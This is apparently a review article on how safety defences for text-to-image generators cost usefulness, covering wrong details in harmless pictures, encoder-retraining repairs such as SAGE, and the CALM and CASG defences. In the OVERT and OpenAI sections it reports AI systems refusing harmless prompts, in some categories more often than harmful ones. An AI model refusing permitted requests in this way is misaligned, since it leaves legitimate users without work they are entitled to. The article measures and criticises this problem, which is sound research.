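A safer generator can lose usefulness in two ways. An edited model may draw a harmless prompt wrongly, such as by showing three dogs when the prompt asks for two. A filtered service may refuse a harmless prompt that its model could draw correctly. The two losses need separate tests, because a refusal leaves no picture to grade and a refusal rate doesn't count wrong pictures.

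### Wrong details in harmless pictures

TIFA breaks a prompt into questions. For "two yellow mugs beside a blue plate", they might ask how many mugs there are and what colour the plate is. A model that can interpret images answers each question from the generated picture, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt:

$$\text{TIFA}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathbf{1}\bigl[a_q=a_q^{*}\bigr]$$

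where $Q$ is the number of questions, $a_q$ the model's answer and $a_q^{*}$ the answer that the prompt implies.

In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues used TIFA to retest eight defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each model generated one image for each of 4,081 harmless prompts, which have 25,829 questions in total. The table also shows GenEval, a smaller test of single objects, pairs, colours and counts. The attack success rate (ASR) is averaged over four sets of attack prompts and the sexual prompts from I2P.

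| Defence | TIFA | GenEval | CLIPScore | FID | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 67.6 |
| RECE | 74.8 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| SLD, medium setting | 73.9 | 58.4 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 59.8 |
| DES | 71.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 2.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.7 | 0.4 |
| MACE | 62.6 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 7.4 |
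| SaFeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 39.5 | 22.4 | 32.3 | 35.1 |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 38.1 |

STEREO searches for strong attack prompts and then fine-tunes the denoiser against them. SaFeR-CLIP, a variant of Safe-CLIP, moves each harmful prompt to a nearby safe one.

DES, which retrains the text encoder to move harmful prompts into safe regions, makes pictures match their prompts less accurately, though this loss hardly appears in the usual measures. Its FID is better than the original model's (16.23 against 17.23), and its CLIPScore is only one point lower. But its score on TIFA, which uses questions about the prompt to check each picture's details, is 4.7 points lower, a relative loss of 6.2%. With about six questions per prompt, this means roughly one extra wrong detail in every three or four pictures. AdvUnlearn, which trains the encoder against attacks, adds nearly one wrong detail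 to every picture.

The damage is uneven across categories. With DES, the score for food fell by 13 points, from 84.1 to 71.1, while the score for spatial relations fell by only about one. AdvUnlearn lost 19 points on counting and 18 on activities. This pattern did not show up in CLIPScore. When Yousaf and colleagues calculated it for each category of DES's pictures, it stayed close to 0.30, including for food.

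Still, CLIPScore is less misleading than the paper's title implies. It ranks the eight defences in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and SLD. AdvUnlearn's score fell by 2.6 points, a tenth of the original, which a careful reader could have taken as a warning. The main mistake was treating a difference of one or two points as negligible. However, CLIPScore can't show which details went wrong, and FID ranked DES above the undefended model.

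Safer generators seem to lose more usefulness on longer prompts. On 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, GPT-4o scored the original model 56.1, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. These are relative losses of 21% and 39%, although the sample is small.

RECE, by contrast, lost only 1.5 points on TIFA's harmless prompts, even though Kil and colleagues had found that nearly half its pictures for one set of attack prompts were irrelevant to the request. A model can evidently draw irrelevant pictures for attack prompts and still draw ordinary scenes well. But TIFA's questions about animals, food and colours don't show how the model handles harmless prompts closer to nudity, such as a swimming lesson or a life-drawing class.

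### When prompts crowd together

Four of the defences (Safe-CLIP, SaFeR-CLIP, DES and AdvUnlearn) retrain the text encoder. Such methods usually protect harmless prompts one at a time, by keeping each prompt's new embedding close to its old one. Small shifts in individual embeddings can still change how the prompts relate to one another. Yousaf and colleagues measured two such changes.

The first is embedding spread. Take $B$ harmless prompts, scale each embedding $z_i$ to length one, and let $\bar z$ be their mean. The spread is the average squared distance from the mean, and the spread ratio compares the retrained encoder $\theta$ with the original one:

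$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2,\qquad R_S=\frac{S_\theta}{S_0}$$

For two embeddings at right angles, the spread is 0.5. If training reduces the angle to 60 degrees, the spread falls to 0.25, so the ratio of the new spread to the original is 0.5. The denoiser then has a smaller difference between embeddings to use when generating two different images.

The second measure, neighbourhood overlap, asks whether each prompt still has the same nearest neighbours. With $N_i^{0}$ for the $K$ prompts closest to prompt $i$ in the original encoder and $N_i^{\theta}$ for the $K$ closest in the new one, it is

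$$J_i=\frac{|N_i^{0}\cap N_i^{\theta}|}{|N_i^{0}\cup N_i^{\theta}|}$$

If four of five neighbours remain, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. If three remain, it is 3/7, or 0.43. In the original encoder, "three golden retrievers" should have "three dogs" and "two golden retrievers" nearby and "cat" much further away. An encoder that moves "cat" into this group may well lead to pictures of the wrong animal.

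Both measures tend to be lower where more utility is lost. DES has a higher spread ratio than AdvUnlearn (0.80 against about 0.72) and also scores higher on TIFA. Across TIFA's categories for DES, Yousaf and colleagues found that the size of the TIFA loss had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbourhood overlap. Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68, and the biggest loss. The researchers call the combination of shrinking spread and changing neighbours "semantic collapse".

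These correlations don't establish that the collapse causes the errors. They come from about a dozen categories in one model, so an extreme case like food has a lot of influence. DES may also have moved the food prompts further from the positions that the denoiser learned to interpret, which would spoil the pictures and disturb the spread and the neighbours at the same time. Average overlap is almost the same for DES (0.52) and AdvUnlearn (0.50), but their TIFA scores differ by 8.5 points. MACE and STEREO lost 18% and 8% of the original TIFA score, and a collapse in the text encoder can't explain those losses because both methods change only the denoiser.

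### Keeping the prompts apart

Changing the embedding space on purpose gives better evidence about cause. SAGE (structure-aware geometric regularisation), the repair that Yousaf and colleagues propose, takes the training objective of DES and adds two terms:

$$L=L_{\text{safe}}+\lambda_u L_{\text{util}}+\lambda_s L_{\text{spread}}+\lambda_l L_{\text{local}}$$

The weights $\lambda$ balance the terms. The first two terms come from DES. $L_{\text{safe}}$ moves the embedding of each harmful prompt towards a chosen safe embedding, and that of the word "nudity" towards a neutral one. $L_{\text{util}}$ keeps the embedding of each harmless prompt close to its original value.

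The third term penalises a loss of spread:

$$L_{\text{spread}}=\max(0,\;S_0-S_\theta)$$

The penalty is zero whenever the new spread is at least as large as the old one, so the encoder can still move prompts further apart. In an experiment, a version that also penalised expansion did worse, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.4%, compared with 1.1% for the version that didn't.

The fourth term preserves neighbourhoods. For each harmless prompt, the program finds the 15 prompts closest to it in the original encoder. It then compares the old similarities within these pairs with the new ones:

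$$L_{\text{local}}=1-\operatorname{corr}(s_{\text{old}},\,s_{\text{new}})$$

Here $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$ are the pairs' cosine similarities in the original and retrained encoders. The loss is zero when the two sets of similarities are perfectly correlated.

The original encoder places some harmless prompts partly in the direction of nudity, so restoring the old neighbourhoods could bring back some of the harm. The program therefore adds the original embedding for "nudity" to each harmless embedding before calculating the new similarities. Without this step, the average attack success rate rose from 1.1% to 4.3%, and the rate on the Ring-A-Bell attack prompts rose from 2.8% to 14%.

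SAGE scored 75.4 on TIFA, less than a point below the undefended model. Its average ASR was 1.2%, compared with 1.0% for DES. The food score recovered to 83.5. Adding only the spread term to DES raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, and adding only the neighbourhood term raised it to 76.0. Adding both gave 75.4, slightly below the neighbourhood term alone, but with a lower ASR (1.2% compared with 1.7%).

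This supports a causal role for the embedding space, and for neighbourhoods in particular. It doesn't fully isolate that role, because either term may also limit how far the harmless prompts move.

SAGE works only for defences that retrain the text encoder, and the developer still has to name the harmful concept. The reported ASR may also be a little optimistic, because Yousaf and colleagues chose 15 neighbours after trying seven values on samples largely from their own test sets. Across those values, the ASR varied between 1.1% and 4.1% with no clear trend. SAGE did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7 and the ASR was 12.2%. AlignGuard, the later name of SafetyDPO, kept about as much utility on that model but had an ASR of 36.5%.

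Covering more harms also appears to reduce usefulness more. When the researchers extended SAGE to violence and illegal activity on Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIPScore fell from 26.5 to 24.9. They give no TIFA score for this version, but the drop is larger than the one-point fall that accompanied DES's 6% loss.

### Refusing the harmless

The second kind of loss is easiest to see with safety-adjacent prompts, which are harmless but close in meaning to harmful ones. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of 4,600 such prompts in nine categories, along with 1,785 harmful ones.

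They began with WildGuardMix, a collection that includes harmless questions likely to make a language model refuse. GPT-4o sorted the questions into the nine categories. Gemini 2.0 Flash, another language model, turned them into image prompts and added variations. For example, a question about James Bond's driving licence became a request for an image of his record at the licensing office. For violence and discrimination, the original questions were too mild or too odd, so Gemini wrote new prompts from a template.

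Gemini next filtered out prompts that had become harmful. Two of the researchers checked 100 prompts per category, and in every category at least 92% of the prompts that Gemini had passed were harmless. After removing near-duplicates, the team gave Chameleon-7B, an open model, each prompt eight times and kept only those it refused often enough. The threshold ranged from one refusal in eight for privacy to eight in eight for illegal activities.

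Gemini created the harmful set by rewriting harmless prompts with as few changes as possible. For example, it changed a prompt for a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger into one for a crime-scene photograph of a dagger beside a body. People checked 200 of the rewritten prompts and judged 4.5% to be harmless.

The test covered five systems and used 200 harmless prompts per category, or 100 for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, which the researchers had to test by hand. Stable Diffusion 3.5 does not refuse prompts itself, so they added an external image checker. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused, except in the last two rows, which show the results for harmful prompts. A "safe response" is a refusal or a picture that at least two of three vision-language models classified as harmless.

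| | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3, API | DALL-E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (individuals) | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| Privacy (organisations) | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 | 7.5 |
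| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Unethical and unsafe actions | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 | 1.5 |
| **Average, harmless prompts** | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 2.0 |
| **Harmful prompts refused** | 48.6 | 57.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 | 3.0 |
| **Safe responses to harmful prompts** | 57.5 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 62.2 | 19.5 |

The team selected prompts that at least one model had refused, so these rates don't estimate how often ordinary users meet a refusal. The pattern across categories is more informative. FLUX1.1 Pro relies on an image checker, which can recognise blood far more easily than a breach of confidence. The researchers set the checker to its lowest tolerance, and the model refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about organisations' public information.

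DALL-E 3 refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts through ChatGPT as through its programming interface (API). Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI filters more strictly for the general public. If so, much of the loss in usefulness depends on how the company sets its filters rather than on the generator.

Some of the refusals may also have been justified, because a harmless prompt can produce a harmful picture that a checker should withhold. When the systems answered the harmless prompts, the three judges found 5% to 11% of the results harmful on average, rising to about a fifth for copyright in most systems.

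In the illegal-activities category, two systems refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, while FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. For example, a request for a video-game scene about planning heroin smuggling was refused, but its real-world counterpart was accepted. Cheng and colleagues say this may indicate critical flaws in the two systems. However, their selection of prompts may partly explain the result, because in this category they kept only harmless prompts that Chameleon-7B had refused all eight times and didn't filter the harmful prompts that way.

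### Asking in safer words

A service could try to avoid needless refusals by rewriting prompts before they reach the filter. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini rewrite prompts about sexual content and illegal activities. Some rewrites kept the sensitive words and added a context such as education. Others replaced those words with vaguer ones, which often changed what the picture would show.

Rewriting reduced refusals but often changed what the prompts meant. For illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusal rate dropped from 48% to 2%, but people judged that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning. At most 44% of users could therefore get what they had asked for, whereas 52% would have got a picture from their original words. Rewriting probably helped more users get what they asked for from DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, which had accepted only 26% of the original prompts.

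For sexual content, 66% of the rewrites kept the original meaning, and the refusal rate fell from 68% to 50.5% for Imagen 3 and from 62% to 42% for FLUX1.1 Pro. This version largely replaced refusals with images of something other than what the original prompt described. Gemini's instruction was to make the prompts "more ethical and safe", which may have led it to change them too much, so a different instruction might improve the results.

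### What developers publish

The systems in OVERT date from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reported both errors for a newer one, the image generator built into GPT-4o. That system has filters on prompts and finished pictures, and the chat model can also refuse before generation begins. OpenAI tested the filters alone and then with the chat model's refusals added. The table converts OpenAI's scores into error rates.

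| Test | Unsafe output (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from human testers | 4.5 → 2.9 | 5.9 → 14.4 |
| Of these, violent, abusive or hateful imagery | 8.6 → 4.8 | 8.3 → 20.5 |
| Of these, erotic content | 2.9 → 2.1 | 8.8 → 11.6 |
| Machine-written test prompts | 3.1 → 2.5 | 10.1 → 17.0 |
| Prompts based on real-world use | 7.1 → 6.8 | 0.4 → 0.7 |

On the human testers' prompts, the extra layer removed about a third of the unsafe output but more than doubled over-refusal. On prompts based on real use, it made little difference to either. The testers were looking for the boundary of the policy, where both kinds of mistake are common, while most ordinary requests are far from it. OpenAI doesn't explain why the unsafe rate is highest on the realistic prompts, but a different mix of subjects could account for it.

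OpenAI counts a refusal as over-refusal only if its own policy allows the request, so under a stricter policy the same refusals can count as correct. At launch, the generator refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. An art teacher might consider that a loss, but under OpenAI's definition it isn't over-refusal. The company also barred users from editing photographs of children and tuned its age classifier to label doubtful cases as children. In its test, the classifier failed to recognise 22% of photorealistic adults as adults, so some adults presumably couldn't edit pictures of themselves. Many people would accept that loss of usefulness to protect children.

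Two later OpenAI system cards report unsafe output but not over-refusal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images violated OpenAI's policy. The filters would have caught 658 of them, leaving 27, or 0.9% of all the images. The card doesn't report how many of the other 2,427 images the filters would have blocked by mistake.

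Images 2.0 also has a "thinking" mode that reasons before drawing. OpenAI trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, and 6.7% of its images violated the policy before filtering, compared with 22% in standard mode. The filters caught a smaller share of the violating images in thinking mode, so the final unsafe rate, 0.8%, was almost the same as in standard mode. A safe picture is a good response to a harmful request, but a surgeon could again get the bloodless abdomen.

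OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, compares two new models with Images 2.0 on another set of hostile prompts.

| Model | Safe picture (%) | Blocked (%) | Unsafe picture shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2 | 23.1 | 1.64 |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 79.4 | 19.2 | 1.41 |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |

Both newer models blocked fewer requests and showed fewer unsafe pictures, but only the drops in blocking are statistically significant. The result is encouraging, but every prompt was an attempt to get a forbidden image, so the test provides no direct evidence about legitimate requests.

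*A Safety Report* gives safe rates on T2ISafety of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. These independent results look much worse than OpenAI's, but the two sets of figures can't be compared because the prompts, judges and policies differ. The report also says that Nano Banana Pro failed by quietly altering prompts to get milder pictures, while Seedream either blocked a request or let seriously harmful content through. A fair test of Nano Banana Pro would need to count refusals and also check harmless pictures for missing details, as TIFA does.

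Tests also need to cover each way of accessing a model. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that the API for GPT Image 2 rejects requests that ChatGPT always accepts, even at the low moderation setting. This is only one complaint, but Cheng and colleagues found the opposite for DALL-E 3, where the API was more lenient.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety on harmful prompts and refusal of harmless ones, and describe it as a fundamental trade-off. A rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orders:

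$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of items. The 0.898 apparently treats each system's result in each broad category as a separate item. These items aren't independent, because the same five systems supply all of them. For the five overall averages, the squared differences sum to 6 and the correlation is 0.7. Five systems in random order would reach at least that figure about 12% of the time. Without Stable Diffusion 3.5, which refused almost nothing, it falls to 0.4.

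The safety scores also depend on whether the judges saw the prompt. They counted 19.5% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's responses to harmful prompts as safe when they saw the prompt beside the picture, and 70.7% when they saw only the picture. The correlation across the five averages is 0.6 with the picture-only scores.

DALL-E 3's API refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and also gave more safe responses to harmful ones. So the other two systems could presumably have been made safer without refusing more harmless prompts.

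The edited models show even less sign of a general trade-off between safety and usefulness. Across the eight defences in the first table, the rank correlation between TIFA and ASR is about −0.1. Safe-CLIP lost the most utility and still had an ASR of 38%, while DES kept far more utility and had an ASR of 1%.

A trade-off does appear when someone makes a single system stricter without making it better at telling harmful content from harmless content. A new layer that can only refuse can never reduce over-refusal, and OpenAI's figures show how quickly over-refusal can grow. Lee and colleagues also found a trade-off when they tried two ways of editing the first block of a text encoder. The milder edit cut nudity on a set of I2P prompts from 24.8% to 7.1%, but it lowered the score for how well pictures matched harmless prompts from 0.310 to 0.273. The harsher edit cut nudity to 0.75% and lowered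 the matching score to 0.187.

Telling harmful content from harmless content more accurately can improve both safety and usefulness. SAGE recovered most of the usefulness that DES had lost, with almost no increase in attack success rate. The condition-by-condition check by Zhu and colleagues caught more harmful images without adding false alarms in their test. Much of the loss measured so far therefore looks like a weakness of particular methods.

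Some loss of usefulness will probably remain even as classifiers improve. Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same request for a picture of an open abdomen, and ten of them want to shock someone with it. If a filter refuses a random half of the requests, it will on average stop five harmful uses and turn away 495 legitimate users. A better classifier can't change that ratio without some information about who is asking or where the picture will go.

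## Can a defence be both broad and selective?

A defence needs to be broad enough to cover many kinds of harm and selective enough to leave harmless prompts alone. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, argue that one popular design can't do both. The developer pools harmful terms of every kind, computes a single unsafe direction or subspace from them, and removes it from every prompt. They argue that a small subspace misses many kinds of harm, while a large one damages harmless prompts about subjects like surgery or boxing.

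*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this design, although it chooses which tokens to edit, and for how many denoising steps, based on the prompt. SLD relies on a similar assumption about the denoiser's predictions, but Park and colleagues analyse only text embeddings.

### How much harm does one subspace cover?

Park and colleagues used the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which can summarise a prompt as one vector of 768 numbers. For each of the seven I2P categories, ChatGPT wrote 30 harmful words or short phrases. The unsafe subspace for a list of terms consists of the $k$ directions that capture most of their embeddings. Coverage is the average share of an embedding's squared length that lies in the subspace:

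$$\text{Cov}(P;U)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\left[\frac{\lVert U^{T}e(s)\rVert^2}{\lVert e(s)\rVert^2}\right]$$

Here $P$ is a set of terms, $e(s)$ is the embedding of term $s$, and the columns of $U$ are the $k$ directions. If the only unsafe direction is (0, 1), the embedding (3, 4) has a coverage of 16/25, or 0.64, and (4, 3) has a coverage of 9/25, or 0.36.

A useful subspace shouldn't depend much on which words are on the list. To test this, the researchers repeatedly drew two separate samples of terms from one category, computed a subspace from each and measured their overlap, which is 1 for identical subspaces. The overlap was 0.34 with five terms per sample and 0.56 with ten. Harmless categories gave similar figures, 0.37 and 0.62. A short list therefore gives an unreliable subspace, whether or not the category is harmful. The paper also reports an overlap of 0.65 for harmful samples of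 20, but it's unclear how two separate samples of 20 could come from a list of 30.

The subspaces of different harmful categories also overlapped little: 0.028 on average, compared with 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.01. However, Park and colleagues first subtracted each category's average embedding, which would have removed any difference from harmless terms that all seven categories shared.

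The next test asked whether a subspace fitted on six categories also covers the seventh. For a left-out category $c$, the held-out transfer ratio is

$$\text{HTR}_k(c)=\frac{\text{Cov}(P_c;\,U_{-c}^{(k)})}{\text{Cov}(P_{-c};\,U_{-c}^{(k)})}$$

where $P_c$ contains the terms of the left-out category, $P_{-c}$ contains those of the other six, and $U_{-c}^{(k)}$ is the subspace fitted on the six. If it covered 80% of their embeddings and 40% of the seventh's, the ratio would be 0.5. In the experiment, coverage of the seventh category stayed far below that of the other six, and adding more directions didn't close the gap.

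This suggests that a list of known harms may not cover new ones, but the ratio probably exaggerates the problem. The subspace was fitted to the six categories, and with 180 directions it could cover all 180 of their terms perfectly without capturing anything general about harm. Coverage also counts the whole embedding, and much of what the embedding of "stabbing" encodes may be unrelated to harm. A subspace could therefore contain the harmful part and still have low coverage.

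The researchers then estimated how many directions it would take to cover all the terms. If $p_j$ is the share of the embeddings' total squared length along direction $j$, the effective rank is

$$\text{erank}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Bigr)$$

Two equally important directions give an effective rank of 2, while two directions with a 90–10 split in importance give about 1.4. Single categories had an effective rank of about 22, and all seven categories together had one of 187. Removing 187 directions would take away about a quarter of the encoder's 768 dimensions.

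Once the average is subtracted, the maximum possible values are 29 for one list of 30 terms and 209 for the pooled list. The harmful terms are therefore very spread out, but a list of 210 assorted harmless words might well be just as spread out, and Park and colleagues do not report a figure for such a list.

### What removal does to harmless meanings

Suppose again that the unsafe direction is (0, 1). Projection removes that direction by setting the second number to zero:

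$$(3,4)\to(3,0),\qquad (4,3)\to(4,0)$$

The two embeddings used to point in different directions, with a cosine of 0.96, but now they point the same way. If the program rescales them to equal length, they become identical. If one stood for a stab wound and the other for a surgical incision, the generator could no longer distinguish them. In a real encoder, removing one direction leaves 767 others in which two meanings can differ. The risk is greater when a defence removes many directions, or when harmful and harmless meanings differ mostly in the part it removes.

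The researchers collected 150 safety-adjacent terms, such as "sparring", "war memorial", "stunt", "wound care" and "butcher shop", to find out which harmless meanings are at risk. They trained a linear classifier to separate harmful terms from ordinary harmless ones about subjects like food and nature. It correctly flagged 94.5% of harmful terms that it hadn't seen in training. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of the ordinary terms, but 27.0% of the safety-adjacent ones.

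"Bleeding" and "skinning" are on both the harmful and the safety-adjacent lists, so no classifier could label them correctly on both. Two terms out of 150 hardly affect the result, but they show how little a single word reveals about a request. A whole prompt gives more context, but the study didn't test whether that makes harmful and safety-adjacent meanings easier to separate.

The classifier also complicates the claim that harmful categories share little structure. A linear classifier scores every term along one direction, so terms from all seven categories must share something that distinguishes them from food and flowers. Detecting harm broadly may be easier than removing it broadly, because one distinguishing feature is enough for detection, while removal has to address everything that could produce the harmful image.

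Park and colleagues also projected out pooled unsafe subspaces of different sizes and counted how many of each term's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. The neighbours of harmful terms changed most, followed by those of safety-adjacent terms and then those of ordinary terms. Larger subspaces disrupted the neighbours of safety-adjacent terms more and eventually affected those of ordinary terms. The order was the same with two other text encoders, a larger CLIP model and the language model T5.

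### A correction for each prompt

Park and colleagues' method, CALM, chooses a correction for each prompt according to the harmful content the prompt seems to contain. It needs no training, but it does need 210 anchor pairs, each with a harmful term and a harmless counterpart. ChatGPT wrote the pairs, which include "corpse"/"mannequin", "shooting"/"photography" and "bleeding"/"redness".

CALM begins by routing the prompt to the categories that seem relevant. For each pair $i$, it checks whether the prompt's embedding $x$ is closer to the harmful term $u_i$ or to the harmless one $b_i$:

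$$m_i=\cos(x,u_i)-\cos(x,b_i)$$

A positive margin means that the harmful term is closer. The program combines the margins within each category into a score that gives more weight to the largest margins, then selects up to three categories with positive scores. If no category has a positive score, it leaves the prompt and the image unchanged.

For each selected category $c$, the average difference between the harmful terms and their counterparts gives a direction $q_c$ of length one. A token $h$ in the prompt needs no correction if

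$$q_c^{T}h+0.05\,\lVert h\rVert\le 0$$

If it fails this test, CALM moves it to the nearest point that passes. With a single category, the new token is

$$h^{*}=h-\bigl(q_c^{T}h+0.05\,\lVert h\rVert\bigr)\,q_c$$

For the direction (0, 1) and the token (3, 4), which has length 5, the formula subtracts 4 + 0.25 from the second number and returns (3, −0.25). The token (4, 3) becomes (4, −0.25). The two corrected tokens point in almost the same direction, so the correction can blur differences in meaning much as projection does. Even a neutral token such as (5, 0) fails the test and moves slightly, to (5, −0.25).

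CALM should still preserve harmless meanings better, partly because it makes no change when a prompt matches no harmful category. Subtracting "mannequin" from "corpse" also cancels much of what the two have in common, such as a human figure, so the correction is less likely to remove those shared features. In a comparison of edits with 16 directions each, using differences between pairs preserved harmless terms better than using harmful terms alone, and routing preserved them better still.

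CALM makes another correction during the first 30% of the denoising steps. The denoiser makes one prediction from the category's harmful terms and another from their counterparts. The difference between them, scaled to length one at each place in the image, is the direction $g_c$. If $r$ is the change that the user's prompt makes to the unconditional prediction, the correction is

$$\Delta r=-3\sum_c w_c\,\max(0,\;g_c^{T}r)\,g_c$$

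where the weights $w_c$ reflect the category scores and add up to 1. The correction may not be longer than $r$ itself. Suppose $r$ is (2, 1) and the only harmful direction is (1, 0). The formula gives (−6, 0), the limit shortens this to about (−2.2, 0), and $r$ becomes about (−0.2, 1). If $r$ had been (−2, 1), already pointing away from the harm, it would have stayed the same.

### Results on old and new generators

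Park and colleagues compared CALM with other defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using three sets of attack prompts and NudeNet to detect nudity in the images. The table includes STG and SGF. STG, from *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), adjusts the prompt's embeddings using the half-finished image. SGF adds guidance from reference images. The first three columns give the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. FID and CLIPScore were measured on ordinary COCO captions.

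| Defence | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff-Atk | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 80.2 | 96.2 | 24.5 | 31.2 |
| SLD | 64.6 | 69.0 | 93.6 | 28.9 | 30.6 |
| STG | 45.6 | 53.5 | 84.6 | 21.7 | 30.6 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 28.4 | 60.3 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| SAFREE with SGF | 7.6 | 25.9 | 58.1 | 26.9 | 30.0 |
| UCE | 11.4 | 26.5 | 41.4 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| CALM | 7.6 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.9 |

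CALM does best or ties for best against every attack, with little effect on FID or CLIPScore. It takes 7.7 seconds per image, compared with 5.5 for the undefended model and 17.7 for STG.

The method also helped on four newer generators, though it worked less well on some of them. The figures are attack success rates on Ring-A-Bell, in per cent.

| Generator | No defence | SLD | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
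| SDXL | 69.6 | 70.9 | 30.4 | 24.1 |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4 | 64.6 | 72.2 | 43.0 |
| SANA1.5 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.8 | 16.5 |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0 | 55.7 | 32.9 | 19.0 |

On FLUX.1, CALM still left more than half the original harm and lowered the text-match score from 31.1 to 28.6. On SANA1.5, it lowered the score from 32.4 to 29.6. Both drops were larger than on COCO captions with the old model.

Nudity attacks are weak evidence of breadth, so two other tests matter more here. In the first, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL checked images from 379 I2P prompts for seven kinds of harm. CALM reduced the average rate from 37.8% to 15.9%, the lowest of all the defences, although a second judge, Gemma 3, placed it about level with SLD and SGF combined. On ViSU, a dataset with 20 harm tags, CALM reduced the rate from 32.0% to 11.5%, compared with 18.0% for SLD and 20.5% for SAFREE. Safe-CLIP reached 9.0%,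 but its developers had trained it on data from the same collection. With only 200 images per method, CALM's lead over SLD could be due to chance.

The evidence that CALM is selective is weaker, because it consists mainly of FID and CLIPScore on COCO captions. Park and colleagues show only a few example pictures for safety-adjacent prompts and report no scores for pictures of surgery or boxing, even though collections like OVERT offer thousands of suitable prompts.

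An ablation also casts some doubt on the importance of routing. On three samples of 30 attack prompts, the ASR was 46% after removing a pooled subspace and 6.7% with CALM. The ASR was also 6.7% when CALM used all seven categories instead of three, though the text-match score fell from 26.8 to 26.3. Correcting the prompt mattered far more, since the ASR rose to 29% without it. Choosing a few categories may still protect harmless prompts, but it made no measurable difference to safety in this test.

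CALM's success is also hard to reconcile with the argument about effective rank. CALM corrects the text using a single direction per category, which should work badly if a category needed about 22. Its good results suggest that a defence can suppress a harm without removing everything its terms have in common.

### Where the argument holds

Finished images provide some support for the argument. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) ran SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with guidance lists for different categories. The table shows the percentage of harmful images.

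| Guidance list | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| All categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

The matching list worked much better than the pooled one for both kinds of prompt. Pooling reduced effectiveness severely for sexual prompts and moderately for violent ones. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to guidance directions partly cancelling one another.

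The proposed remedy, CASG, compares the prompt's guidance with that of each category at every denoising step and steers away from only the closest match. Adding it to SLD reduced harmful images from 12.7% to 10.2% on I2P and from 25.2% to 9.8% on T2VSafetyBench, with almost no change in FID. Having GPT-4o choose the category once, before generation, worked less well, and on one dataset did worse than ordinary SLD. CALM also chooses its categories before generation, so it may miss harm that emerges only as the image forms.

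In Park and colleagues' tests on Ring-A-Bell, CASG helped SLD but raised SAFREE's attack success rate from 27.8% to 72.2%. A single category's subspace can evidently be too narrow.

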